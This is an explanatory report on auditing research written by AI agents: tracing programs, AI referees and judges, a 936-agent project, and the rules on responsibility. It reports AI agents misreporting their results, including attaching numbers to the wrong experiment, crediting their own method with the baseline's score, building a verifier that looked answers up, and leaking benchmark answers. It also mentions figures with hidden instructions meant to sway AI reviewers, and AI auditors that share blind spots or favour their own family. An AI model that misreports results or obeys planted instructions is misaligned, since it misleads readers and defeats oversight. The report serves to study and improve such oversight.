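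Two of the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, without seeing the verdict of a tracing program they had written. Of these numbers, 211 were results, and 158 of those came from the right source. Only six of the remaining 53 were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. One agent had reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another had given its own method a score that belonged to the method it was meant to beat.

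An auditor who only searches the files for each number will therefore miss most of these errors. The tracing program compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label it in the file. It then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program calculates:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 11

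It certifies a number only if the number's words match well enough and p is at most 0.1. The real value has to beat all ten decoys, because p is then 1/11, or about 0.09, whereas beating only nine gives 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Method | Correctly sourced numbers it accepted | Other numbers it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Tracing program | 49% | 13% |
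| Language model shown the best matches | 95% | 36% |

The tracing program is useful mainly for the numbers it certifies. Of the 126 it did not certify, 80 were correctly sourced, so an auditor who treated them all as errors would make many false accusations. The language model accepted nearly all the correctly sourced numbers, but also more than a third of the others. Among numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were correct, so a person could concentrate on those that the methods did not both accept.

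These results come from one benchmark, and the people who labelled the numbers also built the program. But the findings suggest a simple remedy: have software copy each number from the results file into the paper, so that the agent cannot attach it to the wrong experiment while writing.

### 936 agents and 1.92 million linked numbers

*A Society of AI Scientists*, published by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in November 2026, describes how 936 AI agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work over 12 weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to output files. When other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every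 claim they tested.

Accurate numbers did not prevent mistaken conclusions. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof of no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the pattern as a scientific finding. Each point on such a chart can link correctly to its output file. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the research as rigorous but in need of human guidance.

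The project also compared two ways of auditing. One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text of each paper. In a test, the referees objected to 11 of 16 drafts with a known flaw, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts had such a flaw, only about 52% of these objections would be correct, hardly better than chance.

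Reading or running the code worked much better. While the referees were unavailable, the journal's AI editor read the code of three submissions and found serious mismatches between the code and the paper's claims in each. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up instead. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was not significant.

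A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The referees' ratings therefore did not reliably show which criticisms would overturn the conclusion, and no one could have identified those correctly without the data and code.

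### AI auditors with the analyst's blind spots

Suppose an analyst and an auditor each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If they are two copies of one model and miss the same errors, the figure is still 20%. The real figure is probably in between. Maier reports that agents in the 936-agent project shared blind spots because many ran on the same families of models.

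Favouritism is also a concern in *Into the Unknown*, because GPT-6 Astra both judged the papers and wrote the ones with the best results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again. It passed 12 on integrity, compared with six for the original judge. Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's models, so favouritism is unlikely to explain that result by itself. Claude was more lenient with Anthropic's models than with the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two judges also used different software and had different access to files.

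Nobody has established which judge was closer to the truth. Lee and colleagues compared their pipeline's verdicts with the scientists' own criticisms. The verdicts matched all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and about 80% of those about major weaknesses that the pipeline's conditions covered. But this test counted only faults that a scientist had raised and did not measure false alarms, so a judge that failed everything would also have scored well.

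Using auditors from a different company should help. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that MoltJournal, an experimental server for AI-written papers, draws its review panels from different model families where possible and records every review and decision in a public log. The newsletter also describes a protein-design team that gave one agent the sole job of reviewing. The reviewer helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

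People may also try to manipulate an AI auditor. Torres cites cases, documented by the website Retraction Watch, in which published figures contained hidden instructions meant to sway AI reviewers. A person should at least read the auditor's reasons and repeat a few of its checks.

### Cost, secrecy and careless answers

Automated audits take little time and money compared with the work they check. The AI journal in the 936-agent project handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each, although these were the text-only reviews that worked badly. Lee and colleagues' judge, which examined code and logs, took about 63 hours to check all 135 submissions, which the agents had taken 1,943 hours to produce. However, the tracing program could not process 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too big.

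Human time is scarce, so auditors can check a random sample instead of every number. If 10% of the numbers in a paper are wrong, a person who traces 20 of them at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If an auditor checks 300 numbers drawn at random from a ledger of 1.92 million and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The auditor must choose the sample, because an author could select only numbers that are right.

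Analyses of private data are harder to check. A hospital cannot publish patients' records, and a full transcript may reveal them because AI analysts often print rows of data to inspect them. The team can publish the code and fingerprints, and let an auditor work inside the hospital's system. It can also supply artificial data with the same columns, which would let others confirm that the code runs but not that the result is right. For closed models, the record can show the model's outputs but not how the developer trained it or whether its training text included the test data.

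People can fill in a checklist without thinking, and an AI can now fill one in too. A researcher who does not recognise leakage will sincerely report that there is none. AI Snake Oil concedes that a checklist is "far from enough". Still, a false written answer is easier to challenge than no answer, particularly if the code is available.

### What the rules require and who is answerable

Current rules require much less than the sample record contains. Many journals require authors to disclose AI use, and JAIR and the main AI conferences also have checklists or reproducibility statements. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 023* that The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, began in August 2026 to require its contributors to disclose how and when they used AI and which model they used. None of these rules requires authors to report the alternatives that an AI analyst tried and dropped.

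Funders' rules mostly concern data. Since 2023 the US National Institutes of Health has required a plan for managing and sharing data from the research it funds. Its definition of scientific data excludes laboratory notebooks and preliminary analyses, the closest traditional equivalents of an AI analyst's transcript. A researcher could therefore comply fully without letting an auditor see what the AI did.

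Governments have mainly regulated their own use of science. A US executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, directs federal agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, including source code where applicable, unless the law forbids it. But the order covers only what an agency possesses, and an agency that rents a hosted language model does not have the model's code or weights. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

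The rules are clearer about responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said since 2023 that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the work. Stall and colleagues wrote in the same year that AI's "independent agency" raises profound questions about who is responsible for its findings, but they also said that the AGU's ethics policy applies to its members whatever research methods they use. In practice, the human authors are responsible for an AI analyst's mistakes, as they would be for a research assistant's.

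This gives authors a reason to check the work but no extra time to do it, and nobody who signs for 4,632 files has read them all. The table in the thermoelectric study helps because it lists what the authors verified themselves and what they left to AI models. Readers can then decide how much to trust each part, and a journal can reject a paper if nobody checked the most important step.
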